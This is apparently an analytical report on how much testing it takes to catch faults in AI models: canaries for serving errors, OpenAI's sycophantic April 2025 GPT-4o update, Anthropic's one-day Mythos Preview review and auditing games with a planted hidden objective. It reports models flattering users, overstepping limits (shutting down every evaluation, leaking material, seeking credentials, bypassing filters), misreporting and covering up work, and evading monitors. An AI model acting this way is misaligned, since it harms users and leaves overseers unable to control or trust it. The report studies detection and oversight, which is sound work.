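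If a spoiled answer is unmistakable, like Thai characters in an English reply, the expected wait for the first one is 200 prompts, or one hour. The chance of an alarm is 63% within the first hour and 95% within three. If a healthy model also produces such an answer once in 10,000 prompts, the canary will give a false alarm about every two days. Requiring two such answers in the same hour reduces false alarms to about one every seven months, but raises the expected wait for a real alarm to just under four hours.

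Detection takes much longer if a spoiled answer is simply wrong and the healthy model gets 10% of the canary prompts wrong. The fault then raises the error rate from 10% to 10.45%. That is an average of 20.9 errors an hour instead of 20, but chance alone commonly moves the count by four or more. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 28,000 answers, or nearly six days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it needs two weeks.

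Improving the prompts helps more than running the test for longer. If the healthy model gets only 1% of them wrong, the test takes less than 15 hours instead of six days. The operator should also score each step of the work, not only the final result. If Claude recovers from most of its mistakes, so that the fault spoils a tenth of the final results it touches instead of half, a test that scores only final results takes more than four months instead of six days.

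On the same assumptions (half of the affected answers spoiled, a normal error rate of 10% and a 5% false-alarm rate), a canary would have taken about nine days to detect the routing error at its original rate of 0.8%. Anthropic took 30 days to fix it. At the peak rate of 16%, the canary would have taken less than an hour to detect it.

These figures also assume that each prompt has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. Under Anthropic's routing, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message. If the operator sent each hour's 200 prompts as one conversation, it would have only one chance in 100 each hour of reaching a faulty server, and the expected wait would be 100 hours. Each prompt should therefore start a new conversation. The operator should also run the canary separately on every platform that serves the model.

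### Whether a change does harm

An alarm only means that the answers have changed. A single step of fine-tuning is easy to detect and may make no difference to anyone. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study was probably only a change in how the software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could set off their test even with the right model.

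The size of the difference is only a rough guide to harm. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a set of programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were statistically far apart but had almost equally low accuracy, because one endpoint produced faulty code and the other produced nonsense.

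Judging harm requires measuring performance on the tasks users care about and deciding how much loss is acceptable. Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, it knew that the new setting scored slightly worse on its internal tests. It judged the faster answers worth the loss, but users disagreed. A canary would have detected that change at once, but Anthropic already knew about it. Canaries are mainly useful for detecting when something changed, so that engineers can look through that hour's updates and start a fuller evaluation. On 29 August, Anthropic had no such link between a change in performance and the updates made at the time.

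### When the provider can recognise the canary

A fixed prompt that arrives every hour is easy to recognise. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest reseller can send such prompts to the genuine model and all others to a cheaper one. The reseller could also store old answers and return those. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

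Providers can interfere with tests without meaning to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there. A company's own canary can also accidentally be treated differently from customers' requests, for instance if it runs from a staff account. In 2026, two experiments made the Claude Code reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and one of them ran only inside Anthropic.

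The tester can make the tests harder to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts, sending prompts at irregular times and drawing them from a large private collection that resembles normal use. But new prompts have no stored baseline, so the tester must also run them on a trusted reference, which takes more work. A checker can also test ordinary requests after they have been answered. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare distributions of answers from checks that use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. With the seed and a trusted copy of the weights, a checker can rerun any request and compare the answers token by token, so the provider cannot tell in advance which requests will be checked. If the weights are secret, only the provider or someone it trusts with them can do this.

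## Brief trials and user ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version had done well in automated tests and in a live comparison with users, but it turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI withdrew it within days. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although a rough test for it would have taken less than an hour.

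### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

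OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, a little over three days after the rollout began, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. This was quick but could have only a limited effect, since prompts affect behaviour less than training does, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the rollout began.

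OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

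### The checks before release

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model helps malicious users; also its answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on trials | Experienced staff's impression of the model in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
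| Live comparison (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

In a live comparison, a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The hands-on trials, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were the only check that could find a fault nobody had listed in advance, but they produced no number to compare with the other checks' results.

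Accounts differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The team thought the new version was too prone to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language.

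OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the live comparison over its testers.

### Why good ratings were no reassurance

A favourable rating is evidence against a fault only if the fault makes favourable ratings less likely, and sycophancy can make them more likely. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that their answers look better without being better. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to test it. A larger comparison would have measured users' preference more precisely, but not shown whether they preferred better answers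 or more flattering ones.

Later experiments confirmed that people can like answers that impair their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Across this and two related experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again.

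But users don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people advice on economic decisions from either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, so people may like some sycophancy but dislike more. If so, ratings would rise and then fall as sycophancy increases, and a rating alone could not show whether a model is too sycophantic.

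OpenAI could have learned more from the same live comparison by having a judge score a random sample of replies for sycophancy. If 5% of the old version's replies and 7.5% of the new version's were sycophantic, scoring about 1,500 replies from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a small test group could have supplied that many replies within an hour.

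### What a short probe can detect

A spot probe can be run without users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three kinds of test. In the first, the tester asks a factual question, objects to the answer with increasing force, and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. The second measures how often the model agrees with the user's stated opinion. The third, called ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy, or excessive protection of the user's self-image. One of its prompt sets consists of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

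Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from this forum in which the community had judged the writer to be at fault. The 11 models they tested sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Suppose the old version of a model sides with the writer in 50% of cases and the update in 70%. A tester needs about 93 posts for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Running them on both versions takes 37 minutes at 12 seconds a reply. If the rate rises only to 55%, the tester needs about 1,565 posts and more than ten hours, unless the runs are in parallel. OpenAI did not give the size of the April increase in either of its accounts, but users noticed it almost immediately.

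Conlon and Schwardmann ran an even smaller probe. They sent 60 opening messages, each leaning one way on a decision, to 102 models and had another model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning. All 102 gave more arguments for it than against it. Testing whether a new version is more sycophantic than the old one is therefore more useful than testing whether it is sycophantic at all. The probe could detect a large difference, since a chatbot the researchers had told to be more sycophantic scored higher than all 102 models. The first replies in the probe also helped predict how longer conversations would affect people's decisions.

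The result also depends on which older version testers use for comparison. OpenAI rolled back to its March update, but chief executive Sam Altman said the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included March's. Comparing the April update only with March's would have missed any sycophancy they shared. Testers need to keep an older version for comparison or set a fixed limit on sycophancy.

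A short probe can also miss sycophancy because it uses the wrong kind of question. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older types of sycophancy probe and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method, with 30 answers in each. But one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, then accepted the user's framing of a dispute in five of ten prompts sampled from the ELEPHANT benchmark.

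Testers also have to run the probe on the system that people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports differences between a model's chat and developer interfaces on the same 1,000 prompts. Memory can also make a difference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without this background. Profiles drawn from the conversations increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. In *PersistBench* (2026), five models failed much less often without stored memories, though still about 30% of the time. Collecting realistic histories takes weeks, but testers can then replay them against each new version within an hour.

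Another AI model can do the scoring. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that three models used as raters could reliably tell chatbots designed to be very sycophantic from those designed not to be. This was a positive control with an easy contrast, so it does not show that the raters would notice a small change.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Users of a sycophantic chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The chatbot kept no memory between conversations and did not change during the study, so testing it again would have shown nothing new, and the researchers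 had to follow the users for the full three weeks.

Small tests are also likely to miss rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A tester would need to follow about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person, and would also have to recognise the signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Many of these people had used it for weeks or months, so the April update, which was live for only a few days, cannot account for most of the harm.

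### Lack of time and lack of a question

OpenAI would have needed a much longer study to find the long-term effects before release, but it missed the flattery because its release process included no test for it. Another month of the same evaluations and user ratings would probably have led to the same decision.

OpenAI knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. But OpenAI did not require anyone to answer a specific question about sycophancy before releasing the update. When testers felt uneasy about the new version, someone could have turned "it feels off" into the claim that it flattered users more than the old one did, and tested that claim the same afternoon.

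If testers could block any update that felt wrong, they would also block some sound ones, because a change in style can seem wrong simply because it is unfamiliar. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would block eight bad ones and 18 sound ones. Nobody knows the real rates, and OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, too few to show how often its testers were right.

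A probe would reduce the number of sound updates that OpenAI blocks. If OpenAI tested only the 26 updates that worried its staff, a probe with 80% detection power and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about six of the eight bad ones and block about one of the 18 sound ones. This works only if the testers can describe their concern clearly enough for someone to choose the right probe. If they can't, the company still has to decide whether to trust them.

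### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on trials, and improve its A/B tests. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. An hour would be too short for these volunteer trials, since OpenAI took two days to recognise the problem with the April update even with the public using it.

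By August OpenAI had a sycophancy test, which it had lacked in April. On a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real use and elicit bad answers, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early live comparisons, OpenAI scored a random sample of replies and found 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the test uses a similar score, GPT-5 may have learned to write replies that score well, much as GPT-4o had learned to write replies that please users.

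When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer later that year, it said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", in an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The announcement gave no figures. In October the company added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

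In September 2026 OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. This fits the promise of May 2025, but OpenAI had also tightened its rules after its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely.

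Independent evidence on sycophancy is less encouraging than OpenAI's own. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant industry-wide trend among models released since 2024, and every model they tested still flattered users on average. They mainly counted arguments for and against the user's leaning, so a model could drop the gushing praise of April 2025 and still score about the same. A high score alone does not mean that the advice does harm. In their experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot made the decisions of people with opposite leanings more similar, even though it favoured each person's side.

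## One day: Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview before staff use

OpenAI approved its April 2025 update without testing for the fault that mattered. Anthropic did test for a relevant risk in February 2026. Before giving its staff a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, it gave a team 24 hours to find out whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The team found several weaknesses but no reason to hold the model back. It missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only after staff had started using the model.

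### The 24-hour review

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model's weights at various points in training. Until February, staff could use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. They could run it in Claude Code and similar tools, where it acts as an agent on the company's computers.

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than earlier models, so Anthropic added a gate, a point at which a system may not move to wider use until it has passed a stated check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how it worked. The company kept the first usable snapshot out of its agent tools and let only a small testing group use it. Specialists in alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions), interpretability (what happens inside a model) and security then ran about a dozen lightweight assessments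 in parallel. They included the following:

| Assessment | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | The model's conduct in scenarios simulated by another AI model |
| Audit with evaluation awareness suppressed | Its conduct when less able to recognise a test |
| Evasion tests | Its ability to get round safeguards |
| Sandbagging checks | Whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities |
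| Single-pass reasoning tests | How much it could work out without writing any reasoning down |
| Replay | Its responses to a week of real prompts from staff to coding agents |
| Training review | Its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning |
| Security red-teaming | Whether specialists could get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys |

The team combined the findings into a single recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block. Staff got the model on 24 February.

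The replay was the closest of these assessments to real use because its tasks were genuine. But the prompts came from a week when staff were using older models, and people tend to give a more capable model harder tasks and less supervision. Later prompts in a replayed session also reflect what the older model did, so the new model never has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions.

### What a day was enough to find

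The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report, distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which bad aims influence most of what a model does, from misalignment that appears only in narrow, rare situations. A short review is better at finding coherent misalignment, because a fault that affects many situations is likely to turn up in a small sample of them. This reasoning fails if the model can hide its aims whenever it might get caught, so the team also needed to know how good the model was at hiding things.

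The snapshot was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing side-tasks without a monitor noticing. It could also work out more in a single pass through the network, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan something harmful without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic thought the model's competence made such behaviour harder to spot, though still detectable.

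The model refused to help steal its weights or the root keys when security specialists pressured it. In one case, it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it.

One invented step is enough to prove that finding, so a day was long enough to establish it. The refusals are weaker evidence because Anthropic's account of the review does not give the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a bound.

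The review's main conclusion, that the model had no significant coherent misaligned goals, has held up so far. Anthropic still believed this after a much longer assessment.

### What staff use revealed

Once staff were using the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, and the model shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted internal material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Early versions also looked for, and sometimes got, login credentials that staff had chosen not to give them.

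In a few cases the model tried to cover up what it had done. One early version came across the exact answer to an estimation question through a prohibited method. It worked out its own answer without reporting this, and reasoned that the figure it submitted should not be too accurate.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim. But the company admits it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

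Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour in training before it opened the model to staff. The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, and in about 0.2% it responded to an obstacle by giving itself more access to the computer it was working on. A random sample of 1,500 episodes would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case of the second kind. But Anthropic could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work, and a larger sample of training episodes would not have answered that.

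Comparing the new model with the old one would have exposed ChatGPT's flattery but would have been misleading for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested the model's choices separately from its abilities, every version that staff used looked less risky than Opus 4.6. The added danger came from the model's skill, and from staff who trusted it with more access and watched it less closely. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

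### Why the review missed it

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts (records of complete runs). Second, restricting the model to a small group of people limited the variety of tasks it was given. Third, having only 24 hours encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

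With a longer window, the team would have had more transcripts and more time to look for subtler problems, but the simulated sessions would have been no more realistic, and a small group would still have given the model a narrow range of work.

A larger group of users is likely to see rare behaviour much sooner. Suppose 20 testers together get 10,000 responses a day from the model, or 500 each. In one day, they have a 63% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of responses, but only a 2% chance if it occurs in 0.0002%. If 1,000 staff use the model at the same rate, they have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour within three days, while the 20 testers would need five months for the same chance. But by then the model has had three days to do damage with 1,000 users. A small trial with outside partners turned up no reports of serious incidents, which illustrates the problem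 with relying on a small group.

Anthropic plans to rehearse its tests on an even earlier snapshot so it can fix technical problems in advance. It is also building more tests that run inside the agent tools staff use. Neither change requires a longer review. The company still thinks the review was worthwhile as a coarse check for the most acute risks.

### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

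After the review, Anthropic relied on automated monitoring, in which other AI models read records of staff sessions and flag suspicious ones. It published upper limits on how often the monitoring found various behaviours, mostly as shares of completions (single responses from the model). The number of completions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is about three divided by the behaviour's rate.

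| Behaviour | Published rate | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | At least 30,000 |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | At least 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty, such as adding a flaw to software and then reporting it as a discovery | Under 0.0002% of completions | At least 1.5 million |
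| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | At least 1.5 million |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | At least 3 million |

The requirements could be much larger, because a behaviour seen in "under 0.01%" of completions may be far rarer than that. The rates also include only the cases that the monitoring caught. In a test on invented examples of a model reasoning towards harm, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 72%. The figures in the table already allow for such misses if the review's monitors are equally good, because they are based on how often the behaviour was caught.

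They do not account for the similarity between completions from the same session. If each session has 100 completions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so a tester needs about 327,000 completions, from 3,270 sessions, to get the equivalent of 30,000 independent ones.

The same monitor also raises false alarms. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, a rate that would produce 18,000 flags from 1.5 million completions. If a behaviour occurred in 0.0002% of those completions, about three of the flags would be genuine. Anthropic's researchers read around 50 sessions a week, so reading all 18,000 would take them almost seven years. The company therefore uses more software to filter and summarise the flags, and people see only the cases that look most serious, though each extra filter can discard a real case.

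The monitoring also had gaps. It covered most but not all use of the model as an agent, and Anthropic knew of simple ways to disable it. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew of.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

These sample sizes assume the tester has to wait for the behaviour to happen. The forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published a year before Anthropic's review instead estimates how likely the behaviour is on each prompt.

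In a simplified example, a tester measures the probability of a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts. The probability is above one in a billion for 100 of the prompts, above one in 10 million for ten, and above one in 100,000 for one. Each hundredfold increase in the threshold makes the prompts above it ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will produce the harmful answer more than a tenth of the time. The tester can estimate this from the 1,000 prompts without seeing any harmful answers.

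Let q be the share of prompts on which the probability exceeds some threshold, such as one in ten. The formula for clean runs, with q in place of the failure rate, gives the chance of meeting at least one of these prompts in real use. If q is one in 100,000, that chance is 63% over 100,000 prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same calculation after estimating each prompt's risk with its own efficient sampling method.

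Jones and colleagues could predict q for behaviours that had not appeared in the evaluation. To check their predictions, they mostly used the probability of telltale keywords, because the probability of a complete harmful answer was usually too small. The predictions depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal curve, which assumes that the logarithms of the probabilities follow a bell curve, put the highest probabilities somewhat too low, which led to extreme underestimates of q.

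Their forecasts for the worst risk were usually within a factor of ten, which is accurate enough to help a company decide whether to go ahead. A forecast of 0.01% would mean the true rate was probably between 0.001% and 0.1%, and a company might reasonably treat this differently from a forecast of one in a billion.

The method would have helped Anthropic's team most with the replay. The team had a week of real prompts and full access to the model, so it could have estimated, for each prompt, the probability that the model would next do something such as try to get around a block. The forecast would have applied to tasks like those of that week, but not to the harder and less supervised work that staff later gave the model.

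Long sessions also make probabilities harder to estimate. The probability of a particular answer to one prompt is fairly easy to estimate, but a reckless act 200 steps into a task depends on everything the model did before it, so the tester may have to run the whole task many times. The tester must also name the behaviour in advance, and probably nobody in February would have listed "ends every similar evaluation in the company when asked to end one".

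### The full assessment

Anthropic published its full assessment on 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model. Its experts had read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, generated tens or hundreds of thousands more in targeted tests, and used software to screen a significant share of the records from training. The work took many hundreds of expert hours. Fitting even 500 hours into one day would take more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

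The main audit consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, one AI model tried to draw out bad behaviour and another scored the results on several dozen measures. To check the AI scoring in this audit and in the monitoring of training, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and did not find many important misses. Some of these transcripts were chosen at random, which is important because reading only flagged ones cannot reveal what the scoring missed.

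If the 2,300 sessions had been a random sample of ordinary use, they would have had a 90% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,000, but only a 21% chance for one that occurs in one in 10,000. A random sample of 100,000 transcripts would almost certainly include the rarer behaviour, but would have only an 18% chance of including one that occurs in one transcript in 500,000. Targeted tests improve these odds by putting the model in situations where it is more likely to misbehave.

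By April, Anthropic also had a better idea of which situations to test. It had added tests for destructive and reckless actions, and in some audit sessions the model now had real tools on isolated computers, with copies of the company's own code. The assessment was better than February's partly because of what Anthropic had learned from staff use in between. But Anthropic said such behaviour was still hard to test fully outside real deployment.

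In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only when it had already worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit did not detect this behaviour, and more audit sessions would not have helped unless they reused the file. Anthropic says that monitoring of real use does detect the behaviour, but only after it has started.

### Later models

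IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from a security think tank, called the 24-hour review an important but overlooked detail. Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the review for future models. But its system cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September have no section on such a review, so it is unclear whether the company repeated it, changed its length or caught anything with it.

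Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that monitoring of staff use found the model got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. It also interpreted instructions too permissively and made up information that could matter for security. On at least one occasion, several agents working on maths problems with shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another, which the company called a "multiagent turf war". Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this, however long the testing lasted.

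Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic saw these behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the same limit it gave for similar behaviour in Mythos Preview. Because both figures are upper limits, they do not show whether the behaviour became more or less common.

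A check before staff use matters even more for models that a company never intends to release, because there will be no check before a public launch to catch what the first one missed. In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August risk report describes such a model, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and only for internal use.

Mowshowitz agrees that internal use provides valuable evidence if the company monitors it properly, but doubts that Anthropic would always notice a problem. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. In September Anthropic said it had made its monitoring more thorough and its test environments more secure. It also promised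 to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, in addition to its system cards.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so anyone reading a few hundred transcripts for signs of hacking would probably have found nothing. But a tester could have found the unintended internet access in minutes by trying to open an outside website from the test environment.

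## Hours to three days: searching a model for a planted objective

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no coherent hidden aims, but nobody had a list of the model's true aims to check this against. To measure how well such a search works, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know. So they hold auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

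*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes such a game, held at Anthropic. Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with a model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read answers, and it failed. Because only one team had this limited access, we can't tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck.

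### Planting the objective

The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, even where those scores are wrong. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a replica of the model built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using the same three training stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or write numbers with needless decimal places. In the second stage, they trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases. The rebuilt model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. In the third stage, they trained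 the model to keep the objective secret. An automated questioner could often get the rebuilt model to reveal the objective before this stage, but almost never afterwards.

An auditor who chats with the model will notice some strange habits, such as recommending a film or adding a needless decimal place. It is harder to see what these habits have in common.

### Three ways to find it

The winning teams used searches of the training data, sparse autoencoders and unusual ways of prompting the model.

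An auditor who notices an oddity in the model's output, such as chocolate in a recipe that does not need it, can search the training data for an explanation. Semantic search software converts every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor types in a description of the oddity and reads the closest passages. In this game, they include documents that explain the habit as a bias of reward models, and a second search, for "reward model", brings up the others. Each search takes seconds once the software has indexed the data. However, the method depends on documents that describe the objective, and the training data would contain none if the model had developed the same aim through reinforcement learning alone.

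A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into recognisable features. At each token, a layer of the model produces a vector h of several thousand numbers, which mean little individually. The autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a direction that stands for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature at this token, and b is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the f values are zero. To find out what a feature means, the auditor reads the passages where it is strongest. The auditor then looks for features that are active when the model does something odd and checks what else activates them.

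Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on their rebuilt model. They added up each feature's strength at the token that marks the start of the assistant's answer, over many prompts, and examined the top 20. One feature was active both when the model recommended films, added decimal places or exploited other biases and when it read the invented documents, which links these habits to their source. But in the original Llama model the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who did not know the answer might have passed over it, though the researchers did not run an auditing game to test this.

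The third route is to sample the model in a persona other than the assistant. The model was trained to hide its objective when answering as the assistant, but it can also write in other voices. In user persona sampling, the tester has the model write the user's next message. In third-person sampling, the tester gives the model the start of a passage about an assistant that keeps putting chocolate in recipes, and stops just before the cause for the model to complete.

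Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of user-persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples revealed information about the biases. At those rates, a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer requires about 250 user-persona samples, which take 50 minutes at 12 seconds each, or 25 third-person samples, which take five minutes. Someone must still recognise the revealing answer, and the third-person prompt works only if the tester has already noticed the chocolate.

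Neither method worked on the rebuilt model, where the rates were close to zero in 100 samples each. A rate of 11.4% would almost never produce 100 failures in a row, so the difference for third-person sampling is real. The evidence for user-persona sampling is weak, because a rate of 1.2% would produce 100 failures in a row 30% of the time.

### Linear probes

An auditor who already has a specific question can use a much faster tool. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold:

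s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, with an alarm if s > t

The h values are the activations at one token, the w values are weights learned from labelled examples, and t is the threshold. One simple way to set the weights is to take the average activations over examples with the property and subtract the average over examples without it.

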